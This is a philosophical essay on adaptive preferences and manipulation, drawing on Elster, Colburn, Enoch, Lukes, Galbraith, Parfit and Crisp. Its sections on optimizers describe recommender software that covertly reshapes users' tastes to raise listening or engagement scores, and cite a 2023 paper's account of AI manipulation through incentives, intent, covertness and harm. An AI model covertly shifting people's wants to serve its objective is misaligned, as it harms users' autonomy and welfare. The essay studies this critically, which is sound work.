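# Manipulation or adaptation: how to judge wants that an optimizer has shaped

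## Adaptive preferences, manipulation and the question between them

An adaptive preference is a want that a person forms, without deciding to, because of which options seem open. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named the idea in the early 1980s, and economists and philosophers have since used it to explain why people in bad circumstances often say they are content. Manipulation, a much older charge, means getting someone to want or do something by means other than good reasons or open force. Software that companies tune to raise a score, such as the minutes people spend watching videos, can change what its users want, and people disagree about whether those users have adapted to what was on offer or been manipulated.

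### The fox and the grapes

In the Aesop fable that Elster (1983) uses in *Sour Grapes*, a hungry fox jumps for grapes hanging high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks away saying they are sour. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation, and the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Whether a want is an adaptive preference depends on why the person has it. According to Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, people have such wants because they believe some options are out of reach, not because of the qualities of the options that remain.

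Richard Holton observes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable fits the definition a little loosely. The grapes are not sour, so the fox has acquired a false belief. In a cleaner case, he would still think them sweet but stop wanting them, and he would not be mistaken about anything. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum reports a rough test from Elster for telling adaptation from learning. Changes that come from experience are likely to last, whereas adaptive wants change with the circumstances, as when someone prefers the city while living there but the country after moving to it.

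People also deliberately change their wants to fit their circumstances, which Elster calls character planning. Holton's examples are the Stoic and the Buddhist, who work on their desires guided by a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. The fox doesn't plan his change of heart. Elster attributes it to a drive that works "behind his back", and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* traces it to the discomfort of wanting something one cannot get.

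The fox and the Buddhist may both leave the vineyard without wanting grapes, but only the fox's preference is suspect. Elster noticed that adaptation tends to overshoot and to disparage whatever is out of reach, while character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires, can fit them exactly to what is possible. These are only tendencies, so they cannot settle every case. Colburn argues that the problem cannot be just that adaptation is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone planning them. He proposes that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that would stop being the true explanation if the fox knew it. If the fox realised that he thinks the grapes sour only because he cannot have them, he could no longer reject them for being sour. The Buddhist knows exactly why the desire has gone, and knowing this does not bring it back. Colburn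 concludes that adaptation damages autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, whereas character planning can support it.

### Elster's puzzle

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the family of theories that judge a policy by how much welfare it produces, which economists often measure by satisfied wants. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster asks why satisfied wants should decide between policies if people's wants have already adapted to what they expect to get. Suppose that someone shuts the fox out of the vineyard. By the utilitarian's measure, he loses nothing, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so because he was sure he would never get them, and it is hard to justify excluding him by citing an opinion that his exclusion produced. Elster had asked the same question of every variety of utilitarianism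 a year earlier, in an article also called *Sour grapes* (1982).

Holton separates two complaints about the theory. The first is that it gives no guidance. If wants adjust without limit, people will come to want whatever a government does, so "satisfy their wants" rules nothing out. The second is that it gives bad guidance, because the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. On either complaint, the fact that people have what they want is weak evidence that anyone has served them well.

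Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, extended the point to deprivation, arguing that people at the bottom of society adjust their desires to what is feasible, so fulfilling those desires is no sign of a good life. Nussbaum applied this argument to women in India, including severely malnourished villagers in Andhra Pradesh who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached them. She also cites a survey that Sen used, conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows there tended to be worse off.

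But some adaptation is harmless. Nussbaum mentions the child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird, and the short adult who drops the dream of playing professional basketball. Both adapted as the fox did, and nobody should urge them to keep yearning. She argues that the villagers' case is different because people have a right to clean water and adequate food, and Elster offers no theory of what people have a right to. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further, arguing that many wants other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. So showing that a want is adaptive establishes that it is poor evidence about the options behind it, but doesn't settle whether the person would be better off without the want.

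### Manipulation

Provisionally, manipulation is influence on a person that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, while coercion, such as a robber's threat with a gun, leaves them only one acceptable choice. The definition covers flattery, guilt trips, nagging and misdirection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows that it is too broad. Dressing up for a job interview is neither argument nor force, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what to add to the definition (trickery, pressure, some kind of intention), and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers manipulation as a whole poorly understood.

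The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. The fox's want changed because of his options, whereas a victim of manipulation, on Raz's account, may have the same options as before but a corrupted way of choosing among them. This contrast does not cover every case, since some philosophers also call it manipulation when one person rearranges another's situation to change her attitudes.

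### Optimizers and their objectives

All of this assumes that the manipulator is a person. An optimizer is a system in which training or tuning selects or adjusts behaviour because it raises a score, called the system's objective.

Suppose a music app chooses songs to maximize the minutes people spend listening. It records whether the listener stays or skips each song, then plays more of whatever kept people listening, without anyone having to write a rule about which songs those will be. Listening time can rise because the app finds songs that suit a listener's existing taste, or because the songs gradually move that taste towards music that holds people for longer. For example, a woman who loved long, slow albums might find, after a year with the app, that she wants short, loud tracks and listens more than she used to, which raises the app's score.

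A company that treats her extra minutes as proof that it gives her what she wants is reasoning as the utilitarian did about the fox in Elster's puzzle. Her wants do match the supply of songs, but the minutes alone cannot show whether her wants or the songs changed to produce that match.

### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides a vocabulary for cases like this one, where software might manipulate people without its designers intending it. The paper describes such manipulation in terms of four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

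A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the system's reward during training. The music app has an incentive to influence its listeners if changing their taste would increase the minutes they spend listening. The incentive can exist even if the software never acts on it because it lacks the data or training. An app that could barely affect anyone's taste, though, would probably have no incentive to change it. The incentive also depends on how long the score accumulates. One song cannot make anyone a compulsive listener, but software tuned on months of listening has many chances to change a person gradually. Good software can also have an incentive to influence people. A program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more has an incentive to change what they believe, which it must do to be useful.

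*Intent* means aiming at a result, and Carroll and colleagues use the word in a technical sense. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish software that reliably shifts people's tastes because doing so serves an objective from software that does it once by accident. They don't claim that the system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for its safety. The company's intent is separate from the system's, since its managers may aim at longer listening without ever having thought about anybody's taste.

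*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It comes in degrees because a person can be unaware of several things: that software is choosing at all, how it chooses, or how its makers trained it. The woman with the music app may know that software picks her songs but not that it could be changing what she likes. People cannot consent to an influence they do not notice, and they may fail to resist it, which is why Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. Other accounts differ, since a nagging child can manipulate without hiding anything. Covertness is a looser idea than Colburn's covert explanation, which by definition could no longer explain the woman's preference once she learned of it. A notice on the screen might make the app less covert, but she might read it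 and still want the loud tracks for the same reason as before.

Finally, an influence *harms* a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Influence can look manipulative and still do good. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people leave defaults alone, and many would call the result a benefit. Adaptive preferences cause the most trouble when judging harm. The app has deprived the woman of the albums she wanted a year ago but no longer wants. Anyone who calls this change harmful has to explain which of her wants should count, or appeal, as Nussbaum does, to something other than wants.

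### Adapted, manipulated or both

One answer is that her want is adaptive. The app seldom played whole albums and mostly played short tracks, which she came to want without deciding to. On this view, the software is part of her surroundings, like the height of the vine in the fable.

On a rival view, she has been manipulated. Her options had hardly changed, since the albums were two taps away all year. The software shaped her taste song by song, and kept doing so because this increased listening minutes. According to Nussbaum, Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires that someone else induces by deliberately manipulating a person's psychology. But this distinction assumes a deliberate manipulator, and there may be none behind an optimizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case, an algorithm that tries out variations in content and notifications and keeps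 those that increase some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could easily settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

The remaining possibility is that both descriptions are true because they apply to different things. "Adaptive" describes a want by how it arose from a person's options, while "manipulative" describes the conduct that brought the want about. If the software dropped albums from its suggestions because people who hear fewer albums listen for longer, the woman's new taste could be as adaptive as the fox's, and there would still be a complaint to make about how her options shrank. This answer allows both charges where the facts support them, but anyone who uses both words has to prove both things, and evidence that a want has adapted is not evidence of misconduct.

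Where we look for a remedy depends on whether we think the woman has adapted or been manipulated. Someone who thinks she has adapted will examine her options, including what the app offered, what it left out, and whether she had anywhere else to go. The obvious remedy is to give her more choice and see whether her old taste returns. Someone who suspects manipulation will examine whoever or whatever shaped her taste, and ask who made minutes the objective and whether anyone at the company knew what that was doing to listeners. The remedies in that case are a different objective, an honest notice to users, or liability for the company. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a remedy that does little for the listener, as when the company adds albums to the catalogue but its software keeps reshaping her taste, or when it pays a fine but she still has no other way to hear an album.

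## The grapes taken away: adaptation with a wrongdoer behind it

In Aesop's fable, the fox can't reach the grapes because the vine is too high, and nobody has wronged him. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) changes the fable so that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could have reached them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs the story. The fox then comes to prefer going without. Enoch argues that this preference has a defect that the original fox's preference lacked, although the two foxes may feel exactly the same about grapes.

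### The wife who goes hungry

The altered fable illustrates Enoch's answer to a grimmer case. A young woman grows up in a very conservative society where wives commonly go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and prefers it.

She may only be making the best of a bad situation. Enoch calls a preference adaptive only when someone comes to rank the same options differently because one of them is out of reach. If the woman would rather eat properly but fears losing her place in the community, her ranking has not changed, so her preference is not adaptive in this sense. A fox who walks off hungry, still sure that the grapes are sweet, has not adapted either. So suppose instead that the woman would go hungry even if her family offered her an equal share.

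She still makes the final decision about what she eats, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He thinks she lacks nonalienation, which means living by commitments that are really one's own. The hard part is explaining why this commitment isn't hers.

One explanation, which goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that a desire is not fully mine if I wish I didn't have it. But the woman may wholeheartedly approve of her self-denial. By Frankfurt's test, she would then be more autonomous than a wife who resents her own willingness to go hungry, whereas Enoch thinks her approval may only show how deeply the oppression has affected her.

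We cannot tell whether her preference is autonomous from its content alone. Starving so that others can overeat is bad for her and unfair, but Enoch argues that a woman might autonomously choose it out of love in a place where no one expects it of wives. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences still would not be autonomous.

That leaves the history of the want. Every want has causes outside the person, so the history must contain something special, and some philosophers have tried to identify it without making moral judgements, by listing factors such as coercion and manipulation. Enoch objects that it is "not clear in what sense" the deeply oppressed have necessarily suffered either. The woman may have learned the custom from a mother who sincerely believed in it, without anyone threatening or tricking her. He also doubts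 that anyone can define coercion or manipulation in morally neutral terms, and a bare list would not explain why its items undermine autonomy. The philosopher John Christman once proposed asking whether she would have endorsed the preference after reflecting on how she acquired it, but a sufficiently oppressed woman might say yes.

Enoch therefore argues that a preference lacks autonomy if injustice towards the person shaped it "in the appropriate way". The woman's preference came from a social order that routinely violates her rights, and the altered fox's came from a theft. The original fox's preference passes this test because it came from the vine being too high, not from an injustice. Enoch does not claim that this test defines autonomy, since false beliefs and inner conflict can undermine it too. In his view, the degree of damage to autonomy depends on how serious the injustice was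 and how large a part it played in causing the preference.

### A thief who never thought about the fox's wants

Aesop might have wanted the fox to change his mind for the sake of the fable, but Enoch's criterion doesn't depend on Aesop's purpose. If Aesop had eaten the grapes because he was hungry, the fox would still have lost what was his and stopped wanting grapes for the same reason. So a want can have a wrongdoer behind it even if nobody meant to shape it. On Raz's view, manipulation corrupts the way a person chooses without changing the options, so the hungry Aesop would have stolen from the fox without manipulating him.

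Enoch cares about this because it affects consent. He imagines a teenager who dreams of composing, learns that she lacks the talent and comes to prefer philosophy. If she then lets a friend take her instruments, the friend has not stolen them. But if she gave up music because someone had deprived her of opportunities or lied about her prospects, her permission may not have its full force, even if the friend was not responsible. In Enoch's view, the injustice weakens one reason for leaving her alone, but other reasons may remain, including her sovereignty, so he does not conclude that people may overrule her.

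### What counts as "the appropriate way"

Not every want that an injustice helps to cause is suspect. Enoch imagines kidnappers who hold someone for years in a room with a piano and little else. After his release, the victim still loves to play, and it would be strange to say that this love is not fully his own. According to Enoch, injustice makes a preference suspect only if the shaping of the preference is sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust. He admits that this does not fully clarify the matter, and he relies partly on our ability to recognise a deviant causal chain.

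A strict reading of this requirement would exclude his own fable, because the fox responded to the loss of the grapes and would have responded the same way if a storm had stripped the vine. It works better to require only that the changed want concern the thing that the wrong took away. The fox meets this looser requirement, since Aesop took the grapes and the fox stopped wanting them. The kidnapping victim does not, since his kidnappers took his freedom and he came to love the piano. If he had come to prefer captivity, we would judge that preference very differently.

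*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) offers two counterexamples to Enoch. In one, a gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-sufficiency but cannot fight his oppression alone. He grudgingly joins an activist group and comes to value collective action for its own sake. Oppression produced this adaptive preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous. The looser reading can allow for this case, because his society took away his safety and his new preference is about how to work with others. Enoch also allows people to make a suspect preference their own by knowingly endorsing it, but Pettigrew does not discuss this exception.

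The other counterexample is harder to answer. Pettigrew describes a society that lets boys do as they please, believing them to be naturally wise, and corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The girls grow up with sound values because they adapted to restrictions that their society imposed for sexist reasons. Enoch could reply that the corrections themselves wronged nobody, since they amount to decent parenting, and that the injustice lay in the unequal treatment. That seems right to me, but it requires judging which part of an unjust upbringing shaped the women's values, and his criterion gives little help with that.

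Pettigrew also thinks the account may be circular. Imagine a society that trains women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-centred, then gives both the roles they have learned to want. Whether the society oppresses anyone depends partly on whether those wants are suspect, but on Enoch's account, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch anticipates part of this worry by requiring that the injustice differ from the damage to autonomy it is meant to explain. His criterion therefore works best where we can identify the wrong without examining the adapted wants, as with stolen grapes or an unfair share of food. It is little help in judging a system whose only suspicious feature is that it produces the wants it satisfies.

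### Do rulers induce wants or only profit from them?

A social order is also harder to hold responsible than a single person. Elster and the political theorist Steven Lukes disagreed about whether anyone exercises power when people learn to want less. In *Power*, Lukes (1974) complained that political scientists looked for power only where people's interests openly clashed. He argued that preventing the clash is more effective, and he called getting others to have the desires you want them to have "the supreme exercise of power." The everyday means he had in mind were control of information, the mass media and socialization.

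In his 1982 article, Elster quotes this passage and asks whether rulers deliberately induce the wants that suit them or only benefit from them. He finds deliberate inducement implausible because he thinks rulers can produce such attitudes only when they are not trying to. If rulers only benefit, that benefit does not explain why their subjects have these wants. Elster's explanation is that the subjects find constant frustration intolerable and become content with little for their own relief.

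In the book's second edition (2005), Lukes concedes that the passage was ambiguous and that a charge of manipulation needs evidence. But he sees no reason why rulers could not teach resignation on purpose, and he denies that power has to be deliberate. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) gives the example of investors whose decisions put people they have never heard of out of work.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Lukes and Haglund, Elster denies that adaptive preferences can result from power. Yet he grants that rulers can "by their behaviour" induce beliefs and values that serve them, provided they don't try to. If power need not be intentional, inducing them this way is an exercise of power. The two sides still disagree about whether rulers can do so deliberately, and Elster warns that rulers may benefit from beliefs and values they did not cause.

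According to Lukes, the later version of Elster's argument allows one exception. A benefit can help explain a want if someone can specify a feedback mechanism that connects them. Such a mechanism is hard to demonstrate for rulers and subjects, but an optimizer has one built in, because tuning keeps whatever raises the score. If a change in people's wants raises the score, the benefit to the company can help explain why the software keeps producing that change, even if no manager intended it.

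### A platform removes a feed

Suppose a social media platform offers a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The company then removes it and leaves only a feed ranked by software. A year later, most users say they like the ranked feed, and the company cites this as proof that it made the right decision.

The survey does not distinguish between users who may have different reasons for saying they are happy. Some may have learned from experience that the ranked feed is better. Others may still prefer the chronological feed but say they are happy because complaining seems pointless. The political scientist James Scott, whose work Lukes discusses at length, argued that apparent consent among subordinate groups is often a performance of this kind. Users have an adaptive preference only if they have lost their taste for the chronological feed because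 they can't have it, and that preference perhaps has what Colburn calls a covert explanation.

Their satisfaction wouldn't show that they had agreed to the removal, either. Enoch points out that someone who picks the best remaining option consents to it over the other remaining ones, but not to having only those options.

Whether there is a wrongdoer depends on what the company owed its users. A company can ordinarily drop a feature from a free service, which leaves its users in the position of the original fox. If they had paid for the chronological feed, or the company had promised to keep it, they would be in the position of the fox whom Aesop robbed. Any entitlement to the feed must be based on something other than the change in their tastes. A critic who calls the removal unjust only because it altered what people want is reasoning in Pettigrew's circle.

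The company's intent is a separate matter. If its managers dropped the feed to save on maintenance, then like the hungry Aesop, they may have broken a promise, but they were not trying to change what anyone wanted. If they tested the removal, saw that users gradually lost interest in the old feed and spent more time on the platform, and kept the change for that reason, they are more to blame, because they knew they were profiting from a change in people's wants and chose to continue it.

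### Acting on options and acting on wants

Removing a feed changes what people can have or how easily they can get it, and their wants may change in response. Software acts on wants more directly if it detects that a user lingers over angry posts and shows her more of them until she goes looking for them herself. Her options may be the same as before, but she ranks them differently. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether her wants would have changed if her options had stayed the same.

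Often someone acts on both options and wants. In a passage that Lukes quotes from *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill describes how Victorian wives depended on their husbands for nearly every privilege and pleasure, which limited their options. Mill adds that men wanted women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience, and used education to teach girls that submission was their ideal. Changing people's options can also change their wants over time. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners, who fought the mine owners openly but eventually acquiesced. On their reading, the owners' power changed the context in which the miners chose, and this eventually changed the miners' desires and beliefs.

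A platform would do both if it removed the chronological feed and tuned the ranked one to make users want what it showed. Companion apps may be another mixed case, if they take up time that a lonely person could spend with friends and deepen that person's attachment to the app.

### Restoring the option

If the company has only taken an option away, the fitting remedy is to restore it. This reverses what the company did, and nobody has to decide which of a user's wants are real. Pettigrew gives the example of a lesbian in the UK in 2012 who comes to prefer staying unmarried because she cannot marry the person she loves. When marriage equality arrived in 2014, women like her gained the choice without anyone telling them what to want. Lukes likewise thinks people must identify their own interests by choosing independently of the power in question, which they can hardly do while the option is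 missing.

Restoring the chronological feed also provides evidence about why people's wants changed. Elster's test is whether a want changes back when the circumstances do, so users who drift back to it had probably adapted to its absence. Those who stay with the ranked feed may have learned that they like it, but Elster notes that addiction can be irreversible too, so staying does not prove they learned anything.

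The company should add the old feed and keep the ranked one. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that an adaptive preference can be good for the person someone has become, even if her earlier self would have been better off taking a different path. A user who has built her habits around the ranked feed could lose something real if it disappeared. Enoch makes a related point about oppressed women, arguing that taking away someone's best available option without changing the conditions that made it the best adds insult to injury.

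People may also become less content once they have more choice. Elster discusses a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that good prospects raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that good prospects might instead have freed soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that they began to want promotions they had previously written off. Similarly, complaints about the ranked feed might increase after the chronological one returned, and the company would be wrong to conclude from that alone that the remedy had failed.

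Restoring an option helps much less when the software also shapes what users want. A user may still be able to open the old feed but never do so, as with the albums on the music app. The company would therefore also have to change the objective that makes it profitable to keep shaping her taste.

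## Advertising that creates the want it satisfies

Restoring an option gives little protection against someone who shapes the want directly, as advertisers did long before they had software. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that in a rich country, satisfying wants also creates them. This dependence effect sometimes works passively, as when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one. But producers also create wants on purpose, through advertising and salesmanship.

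"One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," Galbraith wrote. He did not object to odd wants. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compared economists who cite strong demand as proof that a country needs more production to a humanitarian who keeps collecting money for hospital beds, refusing to notice that the town doctor is running people over to fill them.

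The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961. According to David Henderson's biography of Galbraith at Econlib, Hayek granted that most wants do not originate with the person who has them. People are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest, including their enjoyment of music and literature, from what they see around them. Anyone who dismisses a want because it isn't innate would have to dismiss all of human culture too.

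Galbraith invited this reply by writing that urgent wants must originate with the person. His main claim, that a want should not come from the same process that satisfies it, is narrower, but Hayek's examples count against it too. A novelist's first book may create the appetite for her second without harming her readers. Galbraith's point about evidence still holds. He formally concludes only that economists cannot assume people are better off at a higher level of production, since their welfare may be the same. The novelist's sales don't prove that she has improved anyone's life either. Finding that out would require looking at what the books do for her readers.

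Henderson adds that producers are less powerful than Galbraith came to believe. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that General Motors, which then built about half of all American cars, could decree what shape a car should have. By 2005 General Motors' market share had fallen by more than half. That counts against the idea that a large firm can make people want whatever it produces, though not against the weaker claim that advertising creates some wants. *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare* (Douglas, 2016) defends the dependence effect against Hayek and draws from it an argument for redistributing income that does not require comparing different people's satisfactions.

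### Parfit's addict

Galbraith also thought that a want advertisers can create cannot be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised an example in which a manufactured want is as urgent as hunger, but satisfying it still does the person no good.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines telling you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake up every morning craving another dose. The craving is not unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would rather not become an addict and will always regret it, but the regret is much weaker than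 the craving.

Parfit calls a theory of well-being Summative if it gives each of a person's desires a number according to its intensity, positive if the desire is fulfilled and negative if it isn't, and adds up the numbers. Suppose that each morning's fulfilled desire for the drug adds 10 and the unfulfilled wish to be free of it subtracts 3. Even if we subtract the 3 every day, a year of addiction adds 365 × (10 − 3) = 2,555 to your total. On a Summative theory, Parfit has therefore done you a great deal of good by making you an addict, a conclusion he finds implausible.

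Parfit revises the theory to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer never to have become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. The daily cravings are not counted separately because you took them into account when you formed those preferences. Simply ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have would not work, because someone in great pain has a strong desire to be out of it and would prefer not to have that desire either. The theory would then imply that the pain is not bad for him.

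Most shoppers, unlike the addict, don't regret what they have come to want, but Parfit gives a reason not to put much weight on that. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would not regret either choice. If the absence of regret proved that he had picked the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. So he also asks what a person would have preferred in the alternatives, and how strongly. This can be hard to establish with advertising. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* discusses the critic Lippke's argument that advertisers sell the consumer lifestyle as a whole along with particular products. Someone who had absorbed that message might globally prefer that lifestyle, and we would have to work out what she would have preferred after a life with fewer advertisements.

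### The cinema and the cosmetics counter

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), the philosopher Roger Crisp objects that persuasive advertising takes away the possibility of deciding. Colburn takes up two of his examples. In the first, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people who arrived with no thought of ice cream want some by the interval. In the second, a shopper says she buys Pongo Peach cosmetics to look good, but she really buys them because advertising has linked the brand to her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp asks whether she would still buy them if the advertisement openly told people with a sense of adventure to use this brand, since the link is ridiculous once spelled out.

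The cinema example comes from a hoax. In 1957 an advertising man, James Vicary, reported that hidden messages had sold popcorn and cola to filmgoers, but he had fabricated the results. Later findings conflict. Jarrett (2013), in *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages*, describes a study in which thirsty students tended to choose a drink whose name had flashed before them for 17 milliseconds, unless the researchers warned them. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, reports hints of an effect in an experiment with 230 people, but none in a follow-up with 146 people whom the researchers had tried to make as thirsty as possible. Crisp's argument requires only that such a technique be possible, but Pongo Peach is a better example of what advertisers actually do.

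Crisp was answering Robert Arrington's *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), which concluded that advertising does not intrinsically or frequently violate consumers' autonomy. Like Hayek, Arrington denies that a want must be innate to be one's own. He asks whether the person accepts it. The teaching notes *Roger Arrington, "Advertising and Behavior Control"* give the example of a woman who becomes aware of a desire for facial cream through an advertisement. The desire is hers if she really wants the cream and doesn't reject the desire. Arrington offers his own shopping as evidence, and Aylsworth quotes him as saying that he often goes back for the same product "without regret or remorse." Arrington also denies that advertisers control anyone, because he defines controlling an action as ensuring every condition necessary for it, and a soft-drink company, for example, doesn't make its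 customers thirsty.

Crisp replies that by this definition, even an evil genius who used mind control to make someone dance a jig would not be controlling him if the method relied on a desire the dancer already had. This example refutes Arrington's definition of control, but his acceptance test is harder to refute. Crisp points out that many people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so an induced desire can conflict with something else the buyer wants, even if she is happy with the cream. However, some buyers may not mind being manipulated in this way.

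Colburn's more general worry about acceptance is that someone may have shaped the desires by which a person judges her other desires. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. The acceptance test implies that her reluctance isn't really hers, yet her wish to be obedient looks much more suspect.

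### An explanation that knowledge would undo

Colburn's solution is to examine what explains the want. In his view, people decide for themselves what is valuable if they meet two conditions, endorsement and independence. Endorsement requires only that the person would judge the thing valuable if she thought about it. A talented pianist and geneticist who goes into cancer research may never have weighed curing cancer against making music, but she could explain her choice if someone asked. Independence requires that her reflection be free from influences that would stop the decision from being hers. Every decision is influenced by something, so Colburn needs a way to identify the harmful influences. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had listed hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence among them and asked for a principle that would explain the list.

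Colburn's answer is that a want lacks independence if it has a covert explanation, meaning one that stops being true once the person knows it. Suppose someone tells a filmgoer about the hidden frames that made her want ice cream. She may find her own reasons for wanting it, which then explain the want. Or she may disown the desire, which becomes an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a sincere preference. The Pongo Peach customer's want also has a covert explanation, because the link between cosmetics and adventure works on her only while she doesn't see it.

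To connect this with autonomy, Colburn compares the reason a person gives for a commitment with the explanation an observer would give. A man who practises the harp may say that playing it well is valuable, and an observer explaining why he practises will normally mention that belief. But if a cult has brainwashed a new member who says she has seen the light, the observer will not simply accept her account. Her view of what is valuable plays no part in explaining why she joined, so Colburn concludes that she has not decided for herself. He claims that a covert explanation is enough to undermine independence, but leaves open whether other things can too.

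Parfit's addict knows that he wants the injection because Parfit addicted him, and knowing this doesn't weaken the desire. One can object that Parfit acted without his consent, or that the supply of drugs does him no good, but not that the cause of his desire is hidden from him.

### The same defect with and without a shaper

The fox and the cinema audience both fail Colburn's test, because the explanation for their preferences could not still apply once they knew it. Only the audience was influenced by another person, the manager who put the frames in the film. But if independence depends on whether the explanation could still apply once the person knew it, the manager's involvement doesn't make the audience's want any more defective than the fox's.

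Suppose a film laboratory accidentally left a few frames of an old ice-cream advertisement in the reel. The audience would want ice cream for the same covert reason, but the laboratory would be careless at worst. Now suppose the manager inserted the frames deliberately and they had no effect, which is what Huestegge's second experiment would lead us to expect. Nobody's wants would change, but the manager would still have tried to influence customers without their knowledge. So the defect in the want and the wrong of covertly trying to shape it can occur separately. When there is a shaper, someone may have to answer for that wrong.

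Enoch would disagree with this, since he thinks that injustice itself can make a want less the person's own. He may be right about consent, his main concern, because a manager who has secretly induced a craving has a weak case for treating the customers' eagerness as permission to profit from it. But learning the truth would give people in both cinemas the same reason to reconsider whether they wanted ice cream, although only the manager's customers would also have someone to be angry with.

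A shaper also makes a practical difference because it can repeat what works. A manager who finds that the frames sell ice cream will probably show them again, whereas the fox's opinion of grapes has no effect on where the vine is.

### Does a covert explanation make a want defective?

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, the philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not established that anything is wrong with wants formed in this way. He considers a filmgoer who learns that the frames caused her preference for ice cream and keeps it anyway. He suspects that Colburn's treatment of such cases relies on an ambiguity between causal and justificatory reasons. The frames caused her preference without justifying it, but the taste of ice cream may justify it whether or not she knows about the frames. If her justification is equally good before and after the discovery, it is hard to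 see what was wrong with the preference before.

Bruckner also notes that Colburn overlooks the difference between why a preference began and why the person still has it. He says this doesn't materially affect his critique, but it does matter for Colburn's definition. The frames started the filmgoer's desire, and that remains true no matter who finds out. So if a covert explanation had to explain how a want began, no explanation would count as covert. The definition has to be about what sustains the want. Once the filmgoer discovers the frames, their effect is no longer enough to sustain her desire, and something else has to.

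On this reading, a want can be acceptable even if the person's own reasons played no part in how it arose, which answers part of Bruckner's objection. Colburn's harp and cult examples may suggest a stricter test that makes all such wants suspect, but that would rule out far too many. A man might have taken up the harp because he was in love with his teacher, and play it 20 years later because he loves the music. He can admit how it started and that won't change why he plays now, so his want has no covert explanation.

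A filmgoer who would happily keep her desire after learning what caused it is a harder case for Colburn, because the explanation for her desire is covert until someone tells her. Bruckner discusses adding a condition that covert influence is a problem only if the person would reject the want on learning of the influence, and he sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic. Bruckner himself thinks people should reflect on both what they want and the process that led them to want it.

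Aylsworth defends a similar condition, which he takes from Christman. A person's desire is autonomous if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process, as long as her reflection is minimally rational, uninhibited and free from self-deception. In his example, Samantha has tried everything to quit smoking and agrees to hypnosis. If the hypnotist succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear, Aylsworth thinks it implausible that the hypnotist has undermined her autonomy. Most manipulative advertising would still fail this condition, because few people think someone else's profit is a good reason to plant a desire in them.

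The added condition gives sensible answers about Samantha and the filmgoer, but the wife who goes hungry might still approve of how she came to do so. Christman could reply that her upbringing inhibited her reflection, but then we would need a way to tell when an influence has inhibited reflection.

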